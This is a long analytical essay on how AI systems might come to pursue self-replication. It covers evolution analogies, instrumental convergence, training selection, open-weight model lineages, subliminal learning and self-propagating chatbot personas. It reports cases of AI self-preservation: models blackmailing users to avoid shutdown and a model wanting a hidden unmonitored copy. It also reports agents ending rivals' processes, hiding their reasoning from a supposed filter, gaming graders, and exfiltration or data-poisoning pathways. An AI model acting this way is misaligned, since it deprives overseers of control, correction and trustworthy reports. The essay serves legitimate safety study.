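The sperm banks are better evidence than the thought experiment, whose outcome is only a prediction. Many couples go through years of fertility treatment to have a child who is genetically theirs, so the genetic link seems to matter to some people. They may want a child who resembles them, or they may want to experience pregnancy. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that people may care about passing on some of their traits, and that a few may really care about their genes. None of this amounts to maximising replication. Someone who wants two children and would be horrified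 to have two hundred has a desire that selection helped to shape, but wants far fewer children than selection favours.

### Are humans a success by evolution's measure?

Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, argued by contrast that evolution had solved its own version of alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. He measured evolution's success by something like the number of copies of a species' genes. By that measure, humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape species. He added that if intelligence usually turned creatures away from reproduction, archaeologists should have found the ruins of intelligent species that stopped breeding and died out. He conceded that we could not be here to look if this had happened to us.

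Several readers objected, correctly, that selection doesn't favour a large total. A gene that gives its carriers a slight reproductive advantage over others but lowers everyone's reproduction can spread until the species dies out, much as non-helpers spread in the earlier example of animals meeting in pairs. Cannell replied that the exact measure didn't matter, because humans do well on any reasonable one.

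We also can't tell what a species' members are trying to do from how numerous they are. Cattle outweigh humans in total body mass because people breed them for food. Their genes are very successful by number of copies, but we can't infer from this what a cow wants.

Cannell's argument works better against the inference that, because humans want other things, the result must be a disaster for what was selected. Hunger, lust, affection for babies and the pursuit of status are not desires to replicate, but they have left the world with more than eight billion people. Imperfect substitutes can serve a target very well for a very long time. To infer disaster from a mismatch, Yudkowsky and Soares need a further premise, that the substitutes stop serving the target as minds gain more power to satisfy their wants directly. The record so far is mixed. Farming and medicine let the population grow enormously,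 while better contraception has helped bring birth rates down to around replacement level.

### Is evolution a good analogy for training?

The other main reply is that we can learn little about AI from human evolution, whatever we can learn from it about humans. Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* argues against Soares's prediction that an AI system's abilities will at some point improve suddenly while its good behaviour fails to keep up. People often support this prediction by pointing to how quickly humans overtook every other animal.

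Pope explains that speed by a limit specific to biology. For most of evolutionary history, whatever an animal learned in its lifetime died with it, and only slow changes in genes carried over. Culture removed this limit by letting humans pass on what they learned, and knowledge then accumulated far faster than genes had ever changed. AI training has no such limit, because a model's weights already store what it learns. Pope accepted that AI systems might speed up progress by helping to produce their own training data, but expected a smaller jump than culture gave humans. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objected that passing on what one has learned is the same mechanism Pope credits for the human leap.

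This dispute is about how suddenly abilities grow. Even if Pope is right about that, people still like sugar and use condoms, so his point about culture doesn't address the mismatch between what selection favoured and what humans want. In the discussion of that response, a defender of Pope's view made a broader argument that does address it. He or she argued that evolution and AI development may share some causes, but that these play different roles in each, so evidence about one yields only trivial conclusions about the other.

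Natural selection acts on genes, which build a brain that then learns for itself, whereas training adjusts an AI model's weights directly and in response to far more feedback. Developers can also anticipate a situation in which a model might misbehave and train on it, while selection could not prepare humans for the contraceptive pill. But both processes shape their products mostly according to behaviour, and different objectives can produce the same behaviour until circumstances change. Although the human example shows that goals can differ from what was selected for, finding out how likely this is in AI requires studying AI systems.

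### When would selection favour a wish to reproduce?

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about humans, billions of years of selection for replication did not give most people a desire to replicate as much as possible. Selection for copying would therefore not automatically give AI systems that desire either. An AI system might spread because people find it charming, without ever representing its own spread.

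Still, humans have had little time to adapt to being able to choose whether to have children. An explicit wish to reproduce can evolve only if some minds understand reproduction well enough to want it, and if wanting it affects how much they reproduce. It has little effect while sex reliably leads to children, because people who don't care about having children have them anyway. Once contraception is available, a desire for children starts to affect how many copies of their genes people leave. Those conditions must then last enough generations for the genes behind the desire to become common.

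Twin studies suggest that the second of these changes has already happened. They estimate heritability, the share of the variation among people in a population that is associated with genetic differences. Among Danish women born between 1870 and 1910, the heritability of fertility rose from near zero before the fall in birth rates to between 0.4 and 0.5 during it. Collins and Page put modern estimates at between 0.2 and 0.4. In the United States, the number of children people want, consider ideal or expect is also heritable, with estimates from 0.24 to 0.76.

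Collins and Page turned this into a forecast. If half of women have one child and half have three, the average woman has two. But three-quarters of the children come from the larger families, so the average child comes from a family of 2.5. If family size is partly heritable, the next generation will tend to have slightly more than two children each. The model in the paper is

change in fertility per generation = h² × (θ − f)

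where f is the average number of children per woman, θ is the size of the family that the average child comes from, and h² is heritability. Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, which makes θ exactly one more than f. With h² at 0.3, fertility therefore rises by 0.3 children per generation once a country has completed its decline. They projected a world fertility of 2.21 at the end of this century, compared with 1.82 under the UN's method, and 2.46 instead of 1.83 in Europe.

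Fertility has not followed that path so far. The earlier *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* (Collins and Richards, 2012) proposed that a recent rise in fertility in developed countries was the start of a broad increase to above replacement. Fertility in the EU has since reached a record low, and world fertility has already fallen almost to the level that Collins and Page projected for 2100. Collins and Page had warned that new ways of living could delay the recovery. In the Price equation, a negative transmission term can outweigh a positive selection term in every generation, because children have fewer children than their parents did.

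*Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues, 2022) makes two objections that would hold even over a long period. One is that the groups with the most children are having fewer too. Fertility fell in 46 of the 48 mostly developing countries the study examined and in all 16 of its groups of Indian women. Among both religious and nonreligious American women, it fell by about 20% between those born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s.

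Their other objection is that children often don't take after their parents. Suppose that high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters each, of whom 80% become high-fertility women themselves. Each then has only 0.96 high-fertility daughters on average. Low-fertility women have 0.33 daughters each, a quarter of whom become high-fertility women. The share of high-fertility women settles at about three-quarters, and the population shrinks by about 1.3% a generation.

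Fixed rates of switching suit religion or custom better than genes, since no child can switch away from a gene that everybody carries. Selection on genes could therefore still win eventually if the environment stopped changing, but it would probably take a long time. In the earlier example, a variant with a 5% advantage took 94 rounds to grow from 1% of the population to half. At 30 years per human generation, that is about 2,800 years. Effective contraception has been widespread for only two or three generations.

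Even then, the result might not be a wish to reproduce. Collins and Page leave open which inherited traits raise fertility, and their candidates include personality and physiology as well as a preference for children. Carelessness with contraceptives would spread just as readily as a desire for a big family if it led to as many births. Such traits would be enough in a stable environment. An explicit wish to reproduce has an advantage over them mainly when conditions keep changing, because a person who wants descendants can find new ways to have them when an old drive no longer leads to births.

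### Minds that can copy themselves

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described present-day humans as out of evolutionary equilibrium, with drives that suit a world they no longer live in. Human biology changes too slowly for selection to correct this soon. But if human minds could run as software, as what he called uploads, they could be copied as fast as they could get hardware, and generations would be much shorter.

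Uploads would meet all the conditions at once. They would understand copying, sexual desire would no longer produce descendants, and a generation might take minutes. Selection wouldn't need a new mutation, because people already differ in how they would feel about copying themselves. If one upload in 10,000 doubled its numbers every month while the others made no copies, its copies would be in the majority after 14 months.

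Bostrom was interested mainly in what such minds would be like apart from their wish to copy themselves. People enjoy humour, games, art and friendship for their own sake, and the capacity to enjoy them presumably helped our ancestors to reproduce. Among uploads that compete for hardware, the most successful might be those that do nothing except work. Some of these activities also serve as displays, like a peacock's tail, which advertise an individual's quality because they are hard to fake, and this might preserve them. Bostrom doubted that it would, since advanced minds might find more efficient ways to prove their abilities.

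In another of his scenarios, uploads hand over more and more of their mental work to specialised modules that do it better, until whole minds disappear and the economy consists of modules, with perhaps nobody conscious in it. The wish to make copies of themselves would have helped the first uploads spread, but it might not survive this stage. If the economy copies whichever modules are useful, a module can spread without wanting copies of itself, as Spiegelman's RNA did.

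## How could an AI system come to have replication as an objective?

An AI system with replication as an objective would choose actions in order to produce more copies of itself, unlike a module that spreads only because it is useful. The system might pursue replication as an end in itself or only as a means to another goal. In the second case, it would stop making copies once they no longer served that goal.

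An AI system could come to have replication as an objective through its own planning, a person's instructions, its training, or selection among systems that already copy themselves. Its behavior would then depend on what it counts as itself.

### Which self?

Suppose a company is about to replace an AI model with a newer one. If the old model's objective were only to preserve its weights, one archived copy would be enough, but an objective of replicating them would favor copies on as many disks as possible, even if nobody ever ran them.

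A running instance is one process on one computer, with its own record of a conversation or task. An instance that aims to preserve itself in this sense aims to keep that process running, and neither the archive nor a thousand other instances of the same model would achieve this.

A system could instead care about preserving its goals. It might then accept the deletion of its weights and of every instance, provided the newer model would pursue the same goals. It would have more reason to resist retraining that changed its goals, even if its weights stayed almost the same. Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that preserving goals is in a sense more fundamental for software than survival, because a program that can copy itself exactly has little reason to value any one implementation. Goals that pass from each system to the next fit Dawkins's broad definition of a replicator,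 even if the successor shares no code with the original.

All three meanings appear in *Risk Report* (2026), in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, assesses how a misaligned model could do great harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists the report's eight pathways to such harm in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). In self-exfiltration, a model moves its weights to computers outside the company's control. In a rogue internal deployment, unauthorised instances keep running inside the company. A model that poisons the training data of future models could pass on its goals without copying any of its weights.

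Models also differ in what they write about their own continuation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 quotes a transcript in which the model asked the company not to stop running it. It wrote that keeping its file on disk would not be enough: "Preservation is a photograph. I want the thing the photograph is of." An automated investigator elicited this in a simulated therapy session, and Anthropic chose the transcript to illustrate how the model can drift from its usual character under long pressure. Anthropic also interviewed three snapshots from different stages of the model's later training, ten times each. The snapshots consistently asked the company to keep the weights of retired versions, and none asked for its own instance to continue.

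### Copies as a means to another goal

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a robot built only to play chess. He argued that unless its designers were very careful, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines and copy itself, because it could not win games while turned off. Bostrom developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps with some other goal, and the thesis holds that a few such goals help with almost any other. Bostrom's list includes self-preservation, keeping one's present goals and acquiring resources. Copying serves several of these goals, though he doesn't list it separately, because a spare copy can keep running if the original is shut down and extra copies can work in parallel.

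Whether copying itself helps an agent depends on its goal and the risks. Suppose an agent has a task that takes an hour, and there is a 1% chance that someone will shut it down first. A second copy with its own 1% chance of shutdown would raise the chance that at least one of them finishes from 99% to 99.99%. But if there is also a 5% chance that someone notices the copying and stops both, the chance of success falls to about 95%, and the agent would do better not to copy itself. Now suppose the goal takes ten years and a single copy has a 50% chance of lasting that long. With two copies, the chance of success would rise to 75%, or about 71% after allowing for the same 5% risk.

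The argument therefore applies only to an agent that has a goal outlasting its current task, anticipates its own shutdown, and can rely on its copies. Exact copies have the same weights, but two of them on one computer may become rivals if each instance's only goal is to finish its own task.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined the general thesis in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) by asking what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. Such an agent leans toward choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and keep more options open later. Gallow found no similar bias toward self-preservation or acquiring resources. Random desires are as likely to favour a world without the agent as a world with it.

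But developers train agents to finish tasks rather than picking their desires at random, and an agent usually has to be running to finish a task. Gallow's result therefore weakens the claim about all possible minds more than the claim about the agents that companies sell.

Even if the argument works, it gives the system a reason to make copies only while they are useful. Training could lead it to value copies for their own sake. *What goals will AIs have?* lists hypotheses about a future AI system. In one, the system comes to value things like knowledge, power and resources because they were correlated with reward in training, and it keeps valuing them where they earn no reward. People can similarly come to value money for its own sake.

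For a model to come to value copying itself because doing so is useful, copies would have to help in many training tasks. There is some basis for expecting this, because developers already let agents start subagents, which are often further instances of the same model. But a subagent usually lasts only as long as its job and doesn't get its own copy of the weights. A model that learned from this to value subagents might like delegating work without caring where its weights are.

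### Instructions to spread

A person could tell an AI agent to get copies of itself running on as many computers as possible. The agent would keep track of how many copies there were, notice when an attempt failed and try something else, so replication would be its objective for as long as it followed the instruction. Computer worms have also spread since the 1980s, but they follow fixed code that represents nothing about spreading.

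An AI agent might pursue replication only because somebody instructed it to copy itself. If the agent included that instruction in every copy, each copy would start with the same objective, whether or not the person who gave the instruction was still involved.

The agent has to be both capable of the task and willing to do it. Most commercial models refuse requests like this most of the time. Anthropic tested Mythos 5, without its additional safeguards, on 61 malicious requests in its coding tool, including requests for surveillance software and tools for attacking websites. Over ten attempts at each request, the model refused 90% of the time, and an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, refused 95% of the time. Someone who kept trying would have a fair chance of getting the model to comply, but would still have to get past the safeguards. With an open-weight model there may be no such obstacle,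 because anyone who has the weights can train the model not to refuse.

Another AI system could also give the order to replicate. Anthropic's automated tests include requests, apparently from another instance of the model, for help sending a copy of the weights to an unauthorised server.

Instructions can also change as agents pass them on. Anthropic found a subagent that cited an order from its supervising agent as approval to edit a running job, although a human had told the agents not to edit it. If someone asked for "a hundred copies and no more", a copy that lost "and no more" while rewriting its notes would leave more descendants than the copies that kept it. The process would start with the person's instruction, but selection would determine which version became common.

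### Motives that get themselves selected

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever in the model led to high scores. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) propose a way to predict which motives this training will produce.

Their model concerns cognitive patterns, which are parts of an AI system's internal workings that influence its behaviour, such as its motives. A pattern affects what the system does in training and therefore its score, and the score determines whether training strengthens or weakens the pattern. Developers then release a system containing the patterns that survived training. A motive is therefore likely to be in the released system if it causes behaviour that leads to its own selection. Fitness in this model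 is a pattern's influence on the released system, rather than the number of copies it leaves.

Quite different motives can be fit in this sense. A "fitness-seeker" wants selection itself or something close to it, such as a high score or release by the developers. A "schemer" behaves well in training because being selected would let it pursue some other goal later. An AI system could also have a jumble of narrower motives, such as wanting to write tidy code, please users and pass tests, which together produce high-scoring behaviour without any thought of selection.

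Suppose one training task in twenty is impossible to do honestly, but the grader will accept a cheat. A model that tries to do every task as the user intended scores 95%, while a model that seeks high scores gets 100%. If each round of training multiplied a motive's influence by its score, the odds of score-seeking would grow by about 5% a round, the same advantage variant B had in the earlier example. Real training is less simple, but it also favors score-seeking.

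A schemer would cheat on those tasks too, and so would a system with a jumble of motives that included a liking for passing tests. All three score 100%, so the scores can't distinguish them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes once a system is in use. When scores are tied, the motives a system ends up with depend on other things, such as which motives are simplest for training to produce or which appear earliest.

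Fitness-seeking doesn't always amount to wanting to replicate. When a company chooses a model for release, it copies the weights onto many machines, so a model that wants to be chosen in effect wants its weights to spread, even if it doesn't think of it that way. A model that only wants a high score on its present task could get the score and have no interest in what happened to its weights afterwards. A schemer would want release, and perhaps copies, only for the sake of its other plans. Much of what Mallen and Shlegeris describe would therefore fall short of replication as an objective, and still more would fall short of replication for its own sake.

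Animals evolved to carry out particular adaptations rather than to pursue replication itself, partly because they could not represent genes. AI models don't have that limitation, since their training data describes how developers train models, and they can sometimes recognise that they are in training. A desire to be selected would still develop only if it earned higher scores than a mix of narrower motives, or if training could find it more easily. It would have an advantage mainly where graders kept changing, because a model that worked out what each new grader rewarded would do better than one with fixed habits.

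Anthropic researchers examined the internal activity of Mythos 5 and found that the model sometimes reasoned about a grader without mentioning it in words. It did this more often as training went on and in training tasks whose graders could be exploited, and less often in settings that resembled ordinary use. The effects were modest. For example, the model tended to emphasise how well it was following instructions. These findings are evidence of a weak form of fitness-seeking, aimed at scores, and have no evident connection with copying.

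*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the model leaves out reflection. A capable system might think about its motives and revise them, so that what scored well in training would no longer determine what it wanted. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model* raised a different difficulty, which is that selection continues if AI systems go on learning after release, so one has to specify when in a system's working life the prediction applies. By then, customers as well as the developer may have influence over the system.

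Some unwanted motives may also be harmless if satisfying them takes few resources. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares them to hunger, which selection made strong but which a meal can now easily satisfy. On this view, the danger arises when an AI system can best get what it wants by escaping its developers' control. Developers might easily satisfy a wish for high scores or for one archived copy of the weights, but not a wish for as many copies as possible, since there could always be more.

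### Selection among systems that already copy themselves

AI systems that already copy themselves with variation could come to have replication as an objective without anyone wanting copies or training the systems to seek them. If some systems are more disposed to make copies than others, and their copies inherit that disposition, it will become more common.

Like variant B's advantage in the earlier example, the disposition will spread only if copies inherit it reliably enough. How reliably they inherit it depends on where it is stored. Exact copies of a model inherit any disposition stored in its weights, but a disposition that exists only as a sentence in an agent's notes may be lost if each copy summarises the notes before passing them on.

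The disposition also has to affect the number of copies. If a company decides how many instances to run, a model's eagerness to copy itself makes no difference unless it influences the company's decision. This route therefore depends on systems that have at least some control over their own copying or can persuade people to copy them.

Selection may spread habits that lead to copying, rather than an objective of replicating. A habit of restarting any process that has stopped would lead to more copies, and so would a habit of making backups out of caution. As with the human wish for descendants, an explicit objective would have an advantage over such habits mainly when conditions keep changing. Conditions do keep changing for programs that spread across other people's computers, because the owners fix the weaknesses that let the programs in and delete the copies they find.

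Selection would also have less to build than it did in animals, because a language model can already represent copying itself, and instances with the same weights can express quite different wishes in different conversations. But most of these wishes, like other information an agent picks up during a session, are not passed on to later copies. If one were, selection would still need many generations to make it common, and people might notice and intervene in the meantime.

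### Rivalry and self-preservation in recent models

Most of the evidence so far concerns survival rather than copying. In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* tested models in fictional situations where researchers had deliberately closed off every harmless way of achieving their goals. The models "consistently chose harm over failure", although they preferred ethical methods when those were available. Some would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*). A model that is shut down can't complete its task, so most of this behaviour makes sense without any desire to survive for its own sake. In some versions, though, models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement, even though their goals did not conflict with the company's. This looks more like concern for survival itself, or like a model playing a part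 it knows from fiction. In either case, the model defended its place in one company and did not try to copy itself.

The 2026 follow-up describes four new kinds of failure in leading models, but copying is not one of them. The four are sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling, and coaching whistleblowers.

The most striking case of rivalry arose from a fault that, according to Anthropic, sometimes started several instances of Mythos 5 in the same workspace while they were working on maths problems. They had to share files, tools and a limit on the use of outside services. Many of the agents ended others' processes and tried to protect their own. Some also disguised what they were doing because they mistakenly believed that a safety filter was reading their reasoning and stopping them. Anthropic found only this one episode when monitoring its own internal use.

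Omohundro's argument fits the episode well. An agent can't solve its maths problem if its process ends or if its rivals use up the shared allowance. But the agents had the same weights, so if they had wanted as many running copies of Mythos 5 as possible, they would have had reason to leave one another alone. Their fighting reduced the number of copies. Each agent seems to have been protecting its own chance of finishing the task. The agents may not have realised that their rivals were the same model, which weakens this evidence against a wish to spread the weights.

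Anthropic later set up conflicts of this kind on purpose. Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) describes agents on one computer system, each instructed to rewrite the same program in a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. Within four hours of noticing one another, they had concluded that their rivals were deliberately interfering and had begun to fight. Their tasks were incompatible, so the agents needed no concern for themselves to come into conflict. Anthropic's own report on the experiments, *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), observes that agents work well with others they can treat as tools, but struggle when they have to treat others as lasting peers with their own goals.

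The Risk Report judges that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that its models are very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has discovered. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's commentary, interprets the reasoning about known misalignment as being that the models' faults don't go beyond trying to do a good job at the given task. The maths agents fit that description, but they also show how much damage such faults can still do.

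Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice something worse. He points out that one of its evaluations gave models unintended internet access 141,006 times, that models hacked real websites in three incidents, and that the company found out only through a later review. He also doubts that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from getting its weights out. If he is right about the monitoring, the absence of any sign of a hidden wish to replicate is less reassuring.

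Anthropic also used AI tools to check several hundred thousand transcripts from the training of Mythos 5, and found no sign of unexpected coherent goals. In about 2,900 automated investigations, the model scored very low for unprompted self-preservation, much like its predecessors. When researchers offered it possible changes to its circumstances, it ranked continued service alongside its successors among the lowest, although its rankings changed when they left out answers that appealed to the benefit to users. In all ten interviews with the last of the three snapshots, the model declined a hypothetical offer of full control over its own deployment. The snapshots themselves warned against taking such calm answers at face value, since training might have produced the calm.

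The model came closest to expressing a wish for replication in another of the simulated therapy sessions. It said it wanted a hidden copy of itself to run without Anthropic's oversight, and later added that the pull toward the copy "didn't evaporate in the last ten minutes". But it spoke of only one copy, and the transcript was one of three that Anthropic had chosen because the model had drifted so far from its usual character.

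None of these results shows an AI system that pursues replication for its own sake. To show that, researchers would need a model that copied itself without being asked, when the copies did not help with its task. The evidence would be stronger if making the copies set back the model's other objectives, and if it kept making them in many different settings.

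## Where do selection pressures on AI systems come from?

Hendrycks argues that AI development easily meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. He expects many agents with different goals and abilities, because companies, armies and individuals want different things from AI. Developers make new agents by adapting or imitating old ones. Traits are inherited even when progress is fast, because each version still resembles the one just before it. People also adopt some agents far more widely than others.

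He compares this to the history of web browsers. Developers kept adding features such as tabs and pop-up blockers, users moved to the browsers they liked better, and Internet Explorer died out. Microsoft built its replacement, Edge, on the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome.

The example also shows that the three conditions are easy to meet. Browsers and phone cases meet them, and both remain under human control. If AI systems meet them too, some systems will spread more than others, but we can't tell from the conditions alone which traits will spread. Hendrycks expects useful systems to spread, but also systems that only appear useful, are hard to switch off, or gain influence over people. Whether he is right depends on who or what selects the systems.

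### Developers and customers

A company that keeps a model's weights on its own machines runs more copies of the model when more customers use it. The company decides which models to train and offer, and customers choose among them. Both favor models that are useful and cheap to run.

Selection pressures can also favor AI systems that only appear to be right. Hendrycks points out that people who grade a model's answers during training can reward only what they believe to be true, so a model that repeats their mistakes may score better than one that corrects them. He also thinks that competition has already made AI less safe. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, whereas language models have picked up abilities that their developers neither planned nor noticed before release. But no program with inspectable rules could do what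 a language model does, so developers had no safer alternative that worked as well.

The campaign for GPT-4o is a clearer case of customers keeping a model in use. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was the default model in ChatGPT, the company's chatbot, for 451 days. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company made GPT-4o available again to paying customers.

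*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of that protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or friend, and about 13% described depending on it, mostly for work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so these figures describe the campaigners rather than ChatGPT's users in general. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts from the following months and also found the more practical complaint that the newer models were not adequate replacements.

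OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026. By then, according to OpenAI (2026), only 0.1% of users were choosing it each day. The protest had kept the model available for about six more months. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, describes supporters still campaigning in October. The model is due to leave OpenAI's service for software developers on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

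Some people loved GPT-4o's manner and pressured OpenAI to keep it available, which didn't require the model to have any wish to survive. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who regards this as a safety problem in itself, since a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. Hendrycks had similarly predicted that a system would be harder to switch off if its users relied on it for their wellbeing.

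But the same trait counted against the model. Wu notes that OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among the improvements in GPT-5, and that a member of its technical staff wrote of GPT-4o, "I hope it dies soon." The company's choice of default probably mattered more than either side's feelings. Most people use whatever model they are given, so one decision can take a default model from hundreds of millions of users to very few.

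In October 2026, one campaigner proposed that OpenAI publish the weights of GPT-4o as an archive. If the company agreed, anyone with suitable hardware could keep the model running, and its survival would no longer depend on OpenAI.

### Open-weight models

Most open-weight models are on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data, including altered versions of one another's models. The most common alterations are fine-tuning, which trains a model further on a smaller set of examples, and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely so the model runs on cheaper hardware. Developers also make adapters, small add-ons to a model, and merges, which combine the weights of two or more models.

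In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used records of these alterations to draw family trees for the 1.86 million models then on the site. Some lines of descent were nearly 40 generations long. In one family of 147 models, descended from IBM's Granite 3.1, the original had 18 children, but only two of them had children of their own.

A model can be copied often without having many descendants. The most downloaded model on the site was a detector of explicit images, while the one with the most models built directly from it was an image generator, FLUX.1-dev. A model that millions of people download and nobody alters has many copies but contributes nothing to later generations, much like the DNA in the hen's wing. Altered models are also widely downloaded. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that fine-tuned models accounted for 21% of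 downloads and models with further general training for another 16%.

Laufer and colleagues also measured how much related models resemble one another by comparing their metadata, the labels on each model's page that record things like its task, languages and licence. Members of a family were more alike than models picked at random, as inheritance would predict. But siblings were more like each other than like their parent, which is odd if changes are random. If each fine-tune changed a random tenth of a model's traits, a child would share 90% of its traits with its parent, but two siblings would share only about 81%, since each would have changed separately. For siblings to be more alike, most of them must have changed in the same direction.

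Licences, for example, differed from the parent's in about 15% of the 320,065 child models for which the researchers could compare the two, and 84% of those changes fitted a single ordering that ran broadly from restrictive to permissive. Google's Gemma licence forbids certain uses, yet developers most often replaced it with licences that contain no such restrictions, sometimes apparently in breach of the original terms. Child models also listed fewer languages than their parents, usually keeping English, and had documentation about half as long.

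Laufer and colleagues interpret these trends as signs of pressure from the market and from developers' habits. They may be right, but the trends are not yet evidence of selection. In the Price equation, a consistent change between parent and child belongs to the transmission term, because it would occur even if every model had the same number of children. To find selection, we would need to know whether models with permissive licences have more children or more downloads than the rest. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that open licences were losing their share of downloads to licences with rules on acceptable use. Licences can therefore become looser from parent to child while stricter ones gain share overall, perhaps because popular new models are released with such rules.

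The study took its traits from the models' labels and documents rather than their weights. A developer can change a model's licence by editing one word, without affecting what the model does. Finding out whether fine-tuning also pushes behaviour in a common direction, for example toward refusing fewer requests, would require testing the models themselves.

Still, nobody can withdraw open weights the way a company can withdraw a service. If a developer finds a dangerous trait in a model after publishing it, copies will remain on other people's computers, and anyone who likes the trait can keep copying the model.

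### Text that trains later models

Models also write training examples for other models, filter the documents that go into training, and grade other models' answers.

A new model can pick up habits from an old model's text even when those habits aren't visible in the text. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves owls, and then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They throw away any answer that contains anything except numbers. They then train a second copy of the same original model, the student, on the remaining lists, without telling it anything about owls. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the owl.

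Researchers disagree about how this happens. One proposal is that making a model more likely to write "owl" also makes it more likely to write certain unrelated numbers, and that training on those numbers makes it more likely to write "owl". Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some support for a simple signal of this kind when they replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that appeared equally often but in no meaningful order. Among small models, students in the Pythia family still acquired between 40% and 92% of the usual preference, but those in the OLMo family acquired only 5% to 36%, so number frequencies can't be the whole explanation.

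Researchers also disagree about whether the effect matters outside the laboratory. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) got meaningful transfer from a prompted teacher in only one of four models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small adapter instead of the original weights. When they trained all of the weights, the effect disappeared. It also faded when the student's standing instructions differed between training and testing. One student named the wolf 50% of the time when the instructions matched but only 13% when it had none, compared with 9% for an untrained model.

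Feng and colleagues reran the comparison, adjusting the size of the training steps for each adapter. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, the student with the smallest adapter named the cat 87% of the time, while the student whose weights were all trainable did so 3% of the time. This agrees with Nief and colleagues. But students with larger adapters also acquired the preference once the researchers penalised large changes to the model, and so did students with all weights trainable when given much more data. The effect therefore doesn't depend on LoRA, and a developer who trains on a very large amount of another model's text can't assume it will be absent.

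Transfer from teacher to student is much stronger when both come from the same original model. Cloud and colleagues had concluded that this was necessary, but Tang and colleagues found weak transfer without it. When both came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, and the typical gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models had started from different random weights and seen their training data in a different order, 19% did, with a typical gain of less than one percentage point. Some models were good teachers but poor students, or the reverse.

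These experiments establish a form of inheritance but not selection, because loving owls doesn't help get a model's text into anyone's training data. A model contributes more text to training data if people use it heavily and publish what it writes, and if its text passes the filters. Other models increasingly run those filters, so it also helps to write in a way that they rate highly.

A hidden preference could still spread by accident. If a developer picks a teacher model because it is excellent at mathematics, the student may also acquire the teacher's other quirks. Biologists call a similar process hitchhiking, in which a gene becomes common because it lies close to a favoured one on the same chromosome. But a quirk is easily lost. If only half of the models trained on a carrier's text picked it up, and it gave no other advantage, its share would fall to about 3% of its starting level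 in five generations. To keep its share steady, carriers would need to train twice as many successors as other models do.

### Prompts and personas that people repost

A persona is a character that a chatbot plays, with its own name, style and professed beliefs. A few paragraphs of text can be enough to make a chatbot adopt one, so a persona can spread without any change to a model's weights.

For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) read hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts whose owners believed they had awakened a conscious being in a chatbot. Lopez reports that such cases were rare before 2025 and surged in April of that year. Nearly all began with ChatGPT, probably GPT-4o. The chatbot personas wrote at length about spirals, recursion and their own awareness. Many users then began posting on their persona's behalf, until the chatbot had written most of what appeared on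 their accounts.

Some of these posts helped to make more personas. "Seeds", as Lopez calls them, are short prompts that bring out a similar character in someone else's chatbot. She tried a few on GPT-5, and about half worked. "Spores" are longer files that define a particular persona, so a user can revive it in a new conversation or on another company's model. There were also manifestos, many explicitly meant to get into the training data of later models. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* says that about 30% of cases led to projects of this sort.

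The replicator here is the text. A seed leaves more copies if it reliably produces a persona, works on many models, and makes the reader want to post it. A persona that begs not to be forgotten gives its user a reason to save and share it, whether or not anything in the model corresponds to the plea. Lopez thinks such patterns most likely emerged without a plan, though she takes seriously the possibility that some are deliberate. She also notes that users most often recovered when the persona told a lie too blatant to believe. If that is typical, selection will favour personas whose claims are harder to check.

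Her evidence is biased, however, because she looked for people who were posting on behalf of their chatbots. She would have missed a persona that kept its user happy in private. We can therefore tell from these cases that some chatbots produce self-spreading personas, but not how often.

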